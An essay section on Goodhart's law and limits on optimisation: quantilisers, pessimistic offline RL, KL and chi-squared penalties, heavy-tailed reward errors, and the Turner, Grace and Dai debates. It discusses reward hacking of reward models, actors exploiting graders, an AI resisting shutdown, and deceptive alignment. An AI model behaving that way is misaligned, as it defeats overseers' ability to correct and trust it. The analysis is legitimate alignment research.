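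The choice also has to be random. Suppose an agent scores each option by its proxy value plus a bonus for being common under D, and takes the option with the highest total. It still puts all its probability on one option, and if D is a continuous distribution, the density ratio at that option is infinite.

Proxy B, which was correct except for a spike over the worst 0.01% of options, shows what the choice of q does.

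| Fraction q | Chance of landing in the spike | Expected proxy score | True value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate D) | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 5% | 1.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Maximise B | 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

With q = 0.01, the quantiliser loses only 1% of the available value on a proxy that ruins a maximiser. But 0.01 is the best of the listed values only because of the spike's width, which the designers would not know. The proxy score keeps rising as q falls, so designers watching it would see steady progress even as the true value collapsed. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, makes this criticism, that adjusting q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly all at once.

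#### What the base distribution has to provide

A cap on the density ratio limits good outcomes as much as bad ones. If human actions would solve a research problem once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantiliser solves it at most once in ten million. It can reliably do only what the people it learned from do at least 1% of the time. This makes it useful for choosing a better-than-usual plan, but nearly useless for finding one that nobody would have thought of.

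The guarantee also allows up to 1/q times the harm that D already does, so this harm has to be small. *when to use quantilization* divides the true value of an action into the proxy score and a hidden part that the designers left out. Suppose the hidden part is never positive and averages −h under D. A q-quantiliser's expected true value is then at least its expected proxy score minus h/q. If h is 0.001, imitating D loses an average of 0.001 through the hidden part, and a 0.01-quantiliser may lose up to 0.1. Quantilising therefore has the better guarantee only if it gives an expected proxy score more than 0.099 higher than imitation does.

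If the hidden part can be arbitrarily large in either direction, the guarantee fails for every q below 1. Suppose that half of the actions people ordinarily take have hidden benefits worth 1,000, and the other half have hidden harms of the same size. The hidden effects average to zero under D, but a 0.5-quantiliser might select exactly the harmful half. According to MIRI, Taylor's own analysis finds that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. That may well be normal for an AI system whose actions have large and lasting effects.

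MIRI reports a further weakness in repeated games, where density ratios multiply across choices. A 0.01-quantiliser that makes five choices can raise the probability of a particular sequence by a factor of 100⁵, or ten billion. Total harm still grows by at most a factor of 100 if it is the sum of the harms from each choice. But limiting each choice gives almost no protection when the harm comes from a combination of choices, such as five harmless-looking purchases that together make a weapon. The agent could instead quantilise over complete plans, which keeps the factor at 100 but makes the selection at each step much weaker.

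*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected harm. It adds that a quantiliser has no particular reason to preserve the rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI's partial answer is that D might give a very low probability to handing a decision over to a maximiser, in which case the quantiliser would seldom do it. But people do build maximisers, so a distribution of human actions may not make this delegation rare enough.

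### Pessimism where data are thin

Quantilisers treat all options alike, regardless of the data on each. Pessimism, a more selective method from offline reinforcement learning, lowers the proxy more at points with less data nearby. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory, contrasts this with the usual strategy for agents that can explore, which is to raise their estimates in unfamiliar places so that they go there and learn. An agent that can't collect new data gains nothing from raising its estimates in those places, so it lowers them instead.

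The reason to limit the optimiser appears even in the simplest decision problem, a choice among slot machines. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows how a machine with few recorded plays can mislead an agent that relies on average recorded payouts. Suppose machine A pays 0.8 on average and the data contain 10,000 plays of it. Another 100 machines pay 0 on average and have one recorded play each. Individual payouts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

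The observed average for machine A will be very close to 0.8. The highest payout among the 100 single plays will typically be about 2.5, so an agent that picks the machine with the highest observed average will pick that one and earn nothing on average. A pessimistic agent might subtract four standard errors from each average, which is 0.04 for machine A and 4 for each of the others. Machine A then scores about 0.76 and the others score at most about −1.5, so the agent picks A.

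To see what this guarantees, let Γ(x) be an error bound for each option, so that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ Γ(x), and let x̂ be the option that maximises g − Γ. Then for every other option x,

f(x̂) ≥ g(x̂) − Γ(x̂) ≥ g(x) − Γ(x) ≥ f(x) − 2Γ(x).

The loss compared with x depends only on the uncertainty Γ at x, not on Γ at the options the agent might otherwise have overrated. Since g − Γ never exceeds the true value, it is a low-sided proxy of the kind Langlois recommends.

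Jin and colleagues prove the same result for decisions over H steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates every action's immediate reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts Γ, and chooses the action with the highest result. If Γ bounds the estimation error at every state, action and step, the regret is at most

2 · E_{π*}[Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_H],

where the average runs over the path of the optimal policy π*. For example, if there are ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and Γ is 0.01 along that path, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, even if the data contain nothing about the rest of the environment.

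Jiang and Xie describe this as the difference between all-policy and single-policy coverage. A method that optimises its estimates as they stand needs data on every policy the optimiser might choose, while a pessimistic method needs data on only one good policy. If the data cover a mediocre policy well and the best one badly, a pessimistic method still does about as well as the mediocre policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes the drawback that a pessimistic agent avoids regions with little data even when their true value is high.

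#### Where the error bound comes from

The theorem requires a Γ that is valid at every point simultaneously. This is a weaker requirement than a uniform bound of ε, because Γ can be very wide where data are scarce, but we still need to know where it should be wide. For slot machines, we can work this out from the standard error, which depends only on the number of plays and the spread of the payouts.

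Jin and colleagues derive a suitable Γ for larger problems by assuming that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Data on one state then help estimate others, and Γ is large only for combinations of features that rarely appear in the data. If the recorded trajectories cover the optimal policy, the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

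There is no comparable formula for neural networks. A reward model gives each response a score with no guaranteed margin of error. Developers can estimate the uncertainty, but the optimiser will then search for responses where g − Γ is too high, including any false peak that the uncertainty estimate missed. Pessimism therefore requires developers to know where the proxy is inaccurate, rather than to make it accurate everywhere. This is probably easier, because a crude warning that a response is unlike the training data could be enough, but it still depends on a claim about regions without data.

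### Why a small KL divergence doesn't cap the ratio

Most developers limit the optimiser in RLHF by the penalty introduced earlier, for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖D) = Σ_x π(x) · ln(π(x)/D(x)),

where D is now the distribution of the starting model's responses. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural, as here. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy. Because it takes a logarithm and then an average, an enormous ratio at one response may contribute very little.

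Suppose some response has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under the starting model, and training moves 1% of the probability onto it and leaves the proportions among all other responses unchanged. Then

KL = 0.01 · ln(0.01/10⁻²⁰) + 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 0.41 − 0.01 = 0.40 nats.

The response has become 10¹⁸ times as likely. A 0.01-quantiliser makes no response more than 100 times as likely as it is under D, but its KL divergence from D is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. That is more than ten times the other policy's divergence, although the quantiliser's probability of producing the rare response is at most 10⁻¹⁸.

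A small KL divergence limits the damage if true values are bounded. By Pinsker's inequality, if true values run from 0 to 1 and the policy is d nats from D, its expected true value is at most √(d/2) below that of D. At 0.02 nats the loss is at most 0.1. Above 2 nats the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. The bound also gives little protection when a single response can do immense harm, because 0.4 nats is enough to make a harmful response that would practically never occur happen once in a hundred responses.

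A penalty is even weaker than a limit because a high enough score can outweigh it, as in the earlier example of the one-in-a-million harmful response. With a penalty strength of 0.1, and all other responses scoring the same, the optimal policy gives even the far rarer response discussed here a probability of 1% once its score is about 4.1 above the rest.

#### When KL does protect

The KL penalty is the right one for a different assumption about the error. For every k above zero,

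E_π[g − f] ≤ (KL(π‖D) + ln E_D[e^{k(g−f)}]) / k.

If the average of e^{k(g−f)} under D is small, then g can't overrate the choices of a policy with a small KL divergence from D by much on average. A comment on the forum post *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* interprets the KL penalty as the best response to an adversary who may choose any error whose exponential has a limited average under the starting policy.

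This condition is much stricter than requiring a small average error, because the exponential gives rare, large overestimates heavy weight. If the errors are normally distributed under D with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the inequality implies that the average overestimate under the policy is at most σ·√(2·KL). At a KL of 0.4 nats, this bound is about 0.9 standard deviations. For RLHF, the strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

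### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, answer this question for the two main cases. They treat the proxy as the true value plus an error, and consider how each is distributed over the starting model's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while stock market returns are a well-known example of heavy tails.

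They prove that if the proxy score has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high expected proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. One can construct such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability that the score exceeds t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds about c or more to the expected score. The table gives the KL divergence for c = 10.

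| Chance that the score exceeds t under D | Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 |
| e^−t (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| e^−t (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no KL divergence by aiming at rarer and more extreme scores. With the light tail, extreme scores are so rare under D that the KL divergence needed stays at about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove in general that when the tail is light, limiting the KL divergence limits the gain.

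If the true value is light-tailed, the extreme scores must come from errors. The policy then gets unlimited proxy reward from a tiny share of its responses, but its true value is hardly any higher because it has barely moved from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though optimisation only fails to improve on the starting model and doesn't lead to the worst possible outcome, as it does with the catastrophic proxies of the last section.

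A cut-off on the score gives the same division. If errors are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, options with very high scores are on average no better than an option picked at random, just as the employer ends up selecting for heavy-tailed luck. A quantiliser with a tiny q would have the same problem.

#### The positive result

Kwa and colleagues also prove that optimisation works if the true value has no upper limit, the errors and the true value are both light-tailed, and the two are independent. The expected true value then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens towards zero.

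The Boltzmann formula suggests why. It multiplies the probability of each response by e^{k·g}, which equals e^{k·f} times e^{k·(g−f)}. If the error g−f is independent of the true value f, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of f, so the true value rises exactly as it would with a perfect proxy. For example, suppose the true value and the error are independent and normal with mean zero, and their standard deviations are 1 and 2. At k = 5, optimisation has raised the expected true value from 0 to 5 and the expected error from 0 to 20. The expected proxy score of 25 is very misleading, but the improvement in true value is still large.

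#### How much depends on independence

The positive theorem about KL divergence requires independence, unlike the negative ones. Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward models probably violate this assumption, and they add that the obvious ways of weakening it make the theorem false.

In one counterexample, the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This proxy is at least as accurate as the one in the previous example at every true value, and exactly right about all the best and worst responses. But as we select for increasingly high scores, nearly all the selected responses have true values between −1 and 1 and large positive errors, because a response with a true value of 10 is far rarer than a mediocre one with an error of 9 or more. The expected true value approaches 1 and never rises much further. With independent errors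 it would keep rising, because the excellent responses would have large positive errors too.

A more basic objection is that the errors people worry about are not independent of the true value. The thermostat's straight-line proxy was most wrong at the temperatures where the true value was lowest. A reward model that gives high scores to persuasive falsehoods makes its largest errors on responses that are worse than average. Independence rules out this pattern, so the theory cannot describe cases where optimisation makes outcomes worse than they were under D. The positive result is best read as a theorem about regressional Goodhart, and it gives no reason to worry less about extremal Goodhart.

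#### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in two of the three cases. The third case, Starling's scores for random tokens, was ambiguous, but those sequences are also the least like anything a language model would write.

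Sampling reveals little about extreme scores, so they also used a search method that changes tokens to increase Starling's reward. The best sequence scored 2.24, while the chat model's average was 0.33. The chat model would produce that sequence with a probability of about e^−1340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. This is a very small gain for a large divergence, and the heavy-tailed theorem needs the opposite.

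These results suggest that heavy tails were not a problem for those two models. They do not establish that the errors are independent of the true value, and a stronger search might have found higher scores. Kwa and colleagues conclude only that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked. They also concede that their bad policies are just one of many families of high-scoring policies, and that training may not lead to them.

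Developers could prevent the problem by capping the reward. A reward on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the one Cross and colleagues use, has no tail to exploit. But limiting the reward may remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if its reward stopped falling at some point.

### Chi-squared penalties

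Another way to fix the KL penalty is to average the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The chi-squared divergence does this:

χ²(π‖D) = E_{x∼π}[π(x)/D(x)] − 1 = E_{x∼D}[(π(x)/D(x))²] − 1.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E_{x∼π} |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(E_{x∼D}(f(x) − g(x))²).

The last factor is the root mean squared error under D. A limit on chi-squared divergence therefore makes ordinary average accuracy sufficient, without assumptions about tails or independence. This limit is also less strict than a cap on every ratio. Jiang and Xie note that the average squared ratio is never larger than the highest ratio, and it stays small if the policy seldom chooses the options with large ratios.

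| Change to D | Highest density ratio | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the top 1% | 100 | 4.6 | 99 |
| Move 1% onto a response of probability 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 0.40 | 10¹⁶ |

KL and chi-squared divergence rank these changes in opposite orders, and only the chi-squared ranking matches the density ratio on which one is dangerous. They also differ when used as penalties. Under a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the rare response needed a score 4.1 above the rest to reach a probability of 1%. Under a chi-squared penalty of the same strength, it would need a score about 2 × 10¹⁷ above the rest, because its probability grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially.

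Kwa and colleagues also cite Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective and proposed penalising changes in how often the policy visits each state. This is a sensible correction for agents that act over many steps, since a small change in actions may lead to very different states. But Kwa and colleagues argue that KL divergence has the same weakness with rare events when applied to states, so the choice of divergence matters as well as whether it compares actions or states.

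The chi-squared penalty has the same drawback as a quantiliser. If an excellent response had a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under the starting model, the penalty would suppress it as strongly as an equally improbable harmful one. The penalty suits a starting model that is already capable and needs only a moderate change in behaviour. For a policy to learn something the starting model essentially never does, developers would have to weaken the penalty so much that the bound would be too loose to be useful.

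### A limit without a known breaking point

All these methods require someone to choose how much optimisation to allow, by setting K, q or the strength of a penalty. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI systems need such a limit because nobody can find out in advance where optimisation becomes harmful.

They start from the claim that a trained model almost never satisfies its objective exactly, because the network cannot represent every function, the data are finite, and training stops before it reaches the optimum. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. They then draw on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal. When the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, optimisation remains useful. As the discrepancy's tail gets relatively heavier, optimisation becomes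 useless and then harmful, and in some cases the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe their version as independence-free, which partly answers the objection to the results of Kwa and colleagues.

Developers can't tell which case applies without measuring the tail of the discrepancy, which requires a mathematical description of the goal. If they had such a description, they wouldn't need a proxy. Maier and colleagues conclude that the harmful case is a plausible default, since a proxy for complex human preferences leaves many things unconstrained. They add that capable agents tend to acquire resources and resist correction whatever their goals, so the result could be an irreversible loss of control. They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's size so that it can't be optimised beyond a certain point.

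The argument that nobody knows when optimisation becomes harmful seems sound, but the argument that harm is the default is weaker. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, and having many unconstrained dimensions does not by itself show that the discrepancy has a heavy tail. The proposed remedies also face the problem of the unknown threshold, because choosing a safety margin requires some idea of where harm begins. Stopping early does not bound the density ratio either, since even a short period of training might make some rare behaviour vastly more common.

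A cap relative to a trusted distribution D removes the need to locate the breaking point. The cap limits the optimised policy's harm to K times the harm D does, whatever the proxy's errors, so if people have used D for long enough to know how much harm it does, they also know the limit. But a policy under this cap can reliably accomplish only what D already accomplishes at least once in every K attempts.

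## The view that accuracy everywhere is the wrong demand

A cap on the density ratio leaves the proxy's errors in place but limits how often the optimiser can reach them. The remaining view is that a proxy doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, and people hold it for different reasons. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that only a badly designed agent needs a score that is right for every conceivable plan. Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, thinks learned values may be close enough to human ones for their errors to be tolerable. Others doubt that sufficiently strange options have a true value for a proxy to match.

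### Agents that don't look for the highest score

In the forum post *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner criticises designs with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Suppose an AI system is meant to make diamonds. The grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield, and the actor's only aim is a high grade. If some plan would cause the grader to wrongly predict a huge number, the actor has an incentive to look for that plan, even if it yields no diamonds. The grader can be a function inside the agent, so the problem arises even if the agent never tampers with a physical device.

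Turner illustrates the alternative with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares only about what his mother would judge to be hard work, while the other cares about working hard. At first they behave alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher if they involve spending time near the teacher. Later he discovers that certain scribbles on a blackboard would make her rating 10 million instead of 8 or 9, so he draws them. The second child has no reason to draw them, because drawing them isn't hard work.

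The first child needs his mother's judgement to be right about everything he could possibly do. Turner considers this hopeless for AI systems, and is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence. He makes an exception for graders that only list a few approved plans. These can't be tricked, but they are useful only if people already know which plan they want.

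Turner makes the same criticism of agents that search all possible plans for the one with the highest expected utility. He says he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions. The inequality from the last section shows how much difference this can make. If an agent draws n plans from a distribution D and takes the one with the highest score, it can choose plan x only if x is among the n draws. The probability of that is at most n·D(x), so the density ratio is at most n. If one plan in a million under D has a wildly inflated score, an agent that considers three plans chooses such a plan at most three times in a million, while an agent that searches every plan always chooses one.

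An agent can also think about how it searches. One commenter on the post points out that an agent that maximises over all plans considers the consequences of carrying out each plan, but never the consequences of using a particular method to generate plans. If it considered the method too, it would predict that an exhaustive search returns a plan that its own grader overrates, and it would use another method.

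#### Would capable systems search anyway?

The most direct reply is that this kind of search may be too useful to give up. Another commenter says researchers will have to find a way to get the benefits of planning safely, unless planning turns out not to work well or people agree not to build systems that plan. Wei Dai adds in another comment that an AI that doesn't maximise would lose to one that does, given equal resources.

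Turner answers that he does not object to planning, and that Dai's claim about competition is backwards. He argues that an agent that searches all plans wastes effort finding the ones that would fool it, and then more effort defending its evaluations against them.

Economic pressure towards maximising may also be weaker than Dai suggests. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that exact utility maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real system falls short of it. She describes a spectrum with a simple thermostat at one end and, near the other, a system that buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. If systems of the second kind do great damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to buy something less extreme. Grace concedes that they would probably still buy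 more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

A third commenter argues that realistic planners choose by softmax (another name for the Boltzmann formula) because always taking the highest of many uncertain estimates selects for noise. Dai replies that softmax changes little when the gap between two options' scores is large. If k times the gap is 10, the higher-scoring option is chosen with a probability of 99.995%. An AI with a flawed goal that expects far more utility from staying on than from being shut down would therefore resist shutdown under either rule.

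#### What about the plans an agent does consider?

Dai also questions whether a limited search is safe. People consider few plans and don't try to deceive themselves, but they still fall for scams, join cults and invent crazy ideologies. Turner replies that in most of these cases someone else is trying to deceive them. Dai thinks that many bad ideologies come from people who sincerely tried to answer hard questions, and that an AI as competent as a whole society would have to search as much as a society does, so it might come across dangerous ideas about as often. Turner then raises his estimate of how common such ideas are, but maintains that building an agent that looks for them on purpose is a mistake.

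The bound of n on the density ratio has a similar weakness, because it is relative to the distribution the agent's plans come from. A commenter on a follow-up post observes that the two or three plans a capable agent considers are not random. Training has shaped the process that generates them, so most of the selection may have happened before the agent compares any scores. Even if the average error is low on the plans that people think of, it could be high on the plans that this process produces.

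Turner's argument also has the least force during training, because the argument concerns what the finished agent wants. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, considers helper models that assist in training or checking a main system. It concludes that the main system is more likely to exploit a flawed helper if the helper supplies the training signal, and less likely to if the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output. In RLHF the reward model supplies the training signal, so training favours overrated responses even if the language model does not have reward as a goal.

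Somebody also has to give the second child his values. When Dai asks how, Turner says he doesn't know how to do it perfectly, but it must be possible because some people do care about working hard. The commenter on the follow-up post thinks the original problem returns at this step. If the trainers sometimes reward pictures of diamonds by mistake, the agent may come to value pictures of diamonds. If they reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, it may fill the universe with quartz. Such an agent is optimising for the wrong thing, even though it isn't trying to fool anyone.

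Turner answers that values needn't be perfect to be good enough, whereas a grader under exhaustive search fails if it greatly overrates even one plan. He seems right about exhaustive search. For agents that search less, his argument requires only that their values be roughly right and that they seldom come across plans that exploit the flaws in those values. These requirements may be easier to meet than accuracy everywhere, but the design alone doesn't guarantee either.

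### Learned values that are close enough

Grace's argument applies even to agents that do maximise. People disagree about values, and probably still would after long reflection. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on accidents in how the reflection went. "Human values" therefore describes a region rather than a single point. If an AI system's values fell within this region, a future under its control would be no worse in expectation than one controlled by some other person.

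Showing that alignment will be imperfect is therefore not enough. One also has to show that the distance d between the learned and intended values is too large, and nobody knows what distance is too large. Grace expects d to shrink with more data. Her main exception is a system that understands its situation and pretends to share people's goals until it is free to pursue its own, in which case d could be any size.

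Grace also disputes the inference that human values are fragile, which Yudkowsky draws from examples of an agent that lacks one human value entirely. The same reasoning, she argues, would make human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look human. But children leave out the nose when they draw from memory, while image generators learn from many examples and produce almost no noticeably deformed faces. Grace shows eight generated faces, without selecting the best, and mentions one exception she once saw, a face made of neon green goo. If AI systems learn her values as well as they learn faces, she thinks they may carry them out better than she does.

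The analogy is good evidence that learned functions don't usually omit whole components. But a face generator draws samples, so it provides evidence about typical errors and how often exceptions occur, but not about the largest error. If a learned score for faces rated an image of green goo highest, a system that searched for the best-scoring image would produce that image every time. Grace's d would have to be a uniform error to rule this out.

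A proxy can also fail badly when value isn't fragile. For f(x) = x, a small change in the option changes its value only slightly, and proxy B leaves out no component of f, yet maximising B loses almost all the value. Grace says she can't think of a concrete utility function that is both close to a human one and disastrous, but such a function might look like a correct one with a few absurd mistakes that nobody would think to describe.

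In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) address Grace's objections one by one, arguing that existing work already answers some and that the others don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk. They think current alignment techniques are probably insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Grace's comparison with other people is also less reassuring than it may seem. AI Impacts, a research project she contributes to, summarises an argument that people who agree about what is good in today's world might, if they had far more power, choose outcomes that others would consider catastrophic. The counterargument is that human values may be similar after enough reflection. If they aren't, an AI whose values lie within the human range could be as bad for most people as a stranger with unlimited power.

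#### Fragile under which changes?

Turner, reviewing an earlier post by Grace, argues that the question "is value fragile?" is incomplete. Fragility measures sensitivity, so one has to say what is changed and what happens afterwards. A small change to the utility function may be disastrous in a powerful maximiser but not in a quantiliser or in one of many systems that people can still correct.

Wentworth prefers to ask under which measures of distance value is fragile, and sketches a simple model. Let x* be the best state of the world. Close to x*, a smooth function f is approximately

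f(x) ≈ f(x*) − ½ · Σ_i λ_i (x_i − x*_i)²,

where λ_i describes how strongly people care about changes in direction i. Suppose λ is 0.01 in one direction and 10 in another, and that maximising the proxy leads to a state 0.3 away from x*. If the shift is in the first direction, it costs about 0.0005. In the second it costs 0.45, roughly a thousand times as much. If circumstances allow the world to vary only in directions that people hardly care about, value isn't fragile.

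Wentworth says the model has many problems. One is that the approximation holds only near x*, so it can't describe a proxy with a false peak elsewhere. But the model does show that two proxies at the same distance d may lead to very different losses, so d alone can't settle the disagreement.

#### Optimisation and reflection

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two claims that are easily confused. The first, which he calls value fragility, is that slightly different value systems, each under extreme optimisation, tend to lead to importantly different outcomes. The second is that people with slightly different psychologies would end up with different values after reflecting. Either could be true without the other. Many people might converge on the same values, and an AI that optimised a slightly wrong version of them could still produce an importantly different future. Or people might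 reach somewhat different values that would lead to similar futures when optimised.

Grace's point about the range of human values is mainly about reflection. The theorems on catastrophic proxies deal with optimisation and treat f as fixed, wherever it came from. Evidence that people would agree after reflection therefore doesn't make a proxy with a false peak safer to maximise.

Carlsmith gives several cases in which fragility fails or is doubtful:

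- An agent that wants at least one paperclip and an agent that wants as many as possible can both be satisfied by the same future.
- Someone whose main concern is to prevent suffering may be content with almost any future that doesn't contain much of it.
- An AI with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty might behave much like one with the right ideas, unless it searches far beyond ordinary options.

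He also suggests that a little concern for other people's values could prevent a disaster. Suppose people could get 90% of the best achievable value from 1% of the universe's resources, and an AI's own goal is satisfied in proportion to the resources it keeps. If the AI maximises a weighted average of the two, it will give people that 1% as long as their values have a weight of just over 1%, because the gain of 0.9 times that weight then exceeds the loss of about 0.01. The part of the AI's objective that represents people's values must still be accurate, but the rest, which can be most of the objective, can be wrong without the result being terrible for people.

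### Errors of unknown direction

None of this yet explains why errors should do harm rather than good. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, shows that an agent that knows only that its proxy is imperfect should maximise it anyway. Let w = f − g be the unknown error, and suppose that w and −w are equally likely for every possible w. Then for any policy π,

E[J_f(π)] = J_g(π) + E[J_w(π)] = J_g(π),

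because the positive and negative errors cancel. The policy with the highest proxy return therefore has the highest expected true return.

People who worry about Goodhart's law must also believe that the proxy's error is more likely to have one sign than the other. In Armstrong's example of a factory, the true goal f is the number of nails and the proxy g is the number of straight pieces of metal. Suppose a default policy makes 100 nails, while maximising the proxy makes 1,000 straight pieces and no nails. The error under the maximising policy is −1,000. If the error had the opposite sign, the true goal would be 2g − f, or twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, and the maximising policy would score 2,000. We expect the negative error because we already know enough about human goals to reject 2g − f as one that nobody has.

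Armstrong expresses the knowledge as a condition. If a default policy π₀ is truly better than the policy π_g that maximises the proxy, then

J_w(π₀) − J_w(π_g) > J_g(π_g) − J_g(π₀).

An agent that knows this should maximise g plus the average of the errors that satisfy the condition, and doing so may favour a very different policy. The more the agent can raise the proxy, the larger the right-hand side becomes and the more errors the condition excludes.

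One commenter on the post points out that how far this helps depends on how the errors of different policies are related. In the example below, each error is equally likely to be positive or negative. The last two columns assume the agent has learned that the ambitious policy is worse than the default.

| Policy | Proxy return | Error | Expected true return at first | If the errors have the same sign | If the errors are independent |
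|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 6 | ±8 | 6 | −2 | 6 |
| Ambitious | 10 | ±20 | 10 | −10 | −10 |

At first the agent chooses the ambitious policy. If the proxy's errors on the ambitious and moderate policies have the same sign, evidence that the ambitious policy is worse than estimated is also evidence that the moderate one is, so the agent chooses the default. If the errors are independent, the agent switches to the moderate policy, which may exploit the proxy in another way.

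Another commenter gives a case in which even detailed knowledge doesn't show when to stop optimising. The true utility is x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so the agent uses x as its proxy. Both x and y need the same resource, so their sum can't exceed 20. Starting from x = 2, optimising the proxy raises true utility from 22 to 30, then reduces it to 20 as x replaces y. If the limit were 12, optimising the proxy would reduce true utility from the start, and if there were no limit, it would never do so. An agent that knows only that its proxy omits something can't tell which of these cases it is in.

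Armstrong's result also concerns expected value. In the table, the ambitious policy is the best initial choice even though it has a 50% chance of returning −10. If such a loss would be irreversible, designers may reasonably want a bound on the error, not just a belief that it averages to zero.

### Where the true function may be undefined

Another commenter objects to the subtraction f − g itself. If f is one person's sense of beauty, nobody can observe it directly. We have only what that person says about a finite number of things, which is already a measurement of f.

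Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher who has written a series of posts on Goodhart's law, goes further and denies that people have a set of true values inside them. A human being is a collection of atoms that behaves like an agent only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. Inferring a person's values requires theoretical choices, such as which atoms count as part of the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times. Different choices may give similar answers about ordinary life but incompatible answers about circumstances nobody has experienced.

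Wentworth, who defends the 2ε bound, makes a similar point. He thinks that in the hard version of the problem, there may be no privileged notion of what someone values, by that person's own standards, far outside familiar conditions. This complicates his claim that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalisation, because generalising well means continuing to match f in new conditions, and there may be no f there to match.

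#### What becomes of the error bound

Suppose f(x) = x for x between 0 and 1 and is undefined above 1, while g(x) = x for x between 0 and 2. The uniform error is zero where f is defined, but maximising g leads to x = 2, where the regret is undefined because f(2) has no value. There are at least three ways to restore a meaningful guarantee.

The simplest alternative to requiring accuracy everywhere is to keep the optimiser inside the region S where f is defined. The 2ε proof then works as before, with regret measured against the best option in S. But this restricts the optimiser, and someone has to know where S ends.

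Alternatively, we can replace f with the set of all functions that count as reasonable extensions of a person's values. Suppose three equally reasonable ways of reflecting would lead someone to value an unfamiliar future at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. The proxy has to give this future a single score. A score of 0.55 minimises the largest error, but is still off by 0.35 on two of the three views. In general, if the reasonable values of an option span a range of r, any proxy is off by at least r/2 on at least one of them. More data can't reduce this error, because the extensions would disagree even if we knew each one exactly.

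A pessimistic rule can still guarantee the person 0.6 in this case. It scores each option by its lowest reasonable value, so the unfamiliar future gets 0.2, and an optimiser will prefer a familiar option that is worth 0.6 on every view. If the most favourable view is right, the person misses a future worth 0.9.

The last possibility is to define f by choice, for example by defining a person's values as whatever they would endorse after a specified process of reflection. A uniform bound is then meaningful everywhere, but it guarantees only that the proxy matches the result of the chosen process. People who would have chosen a different process have no reason to be satisfied with that guarantee.

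#### Clear cases far from experience

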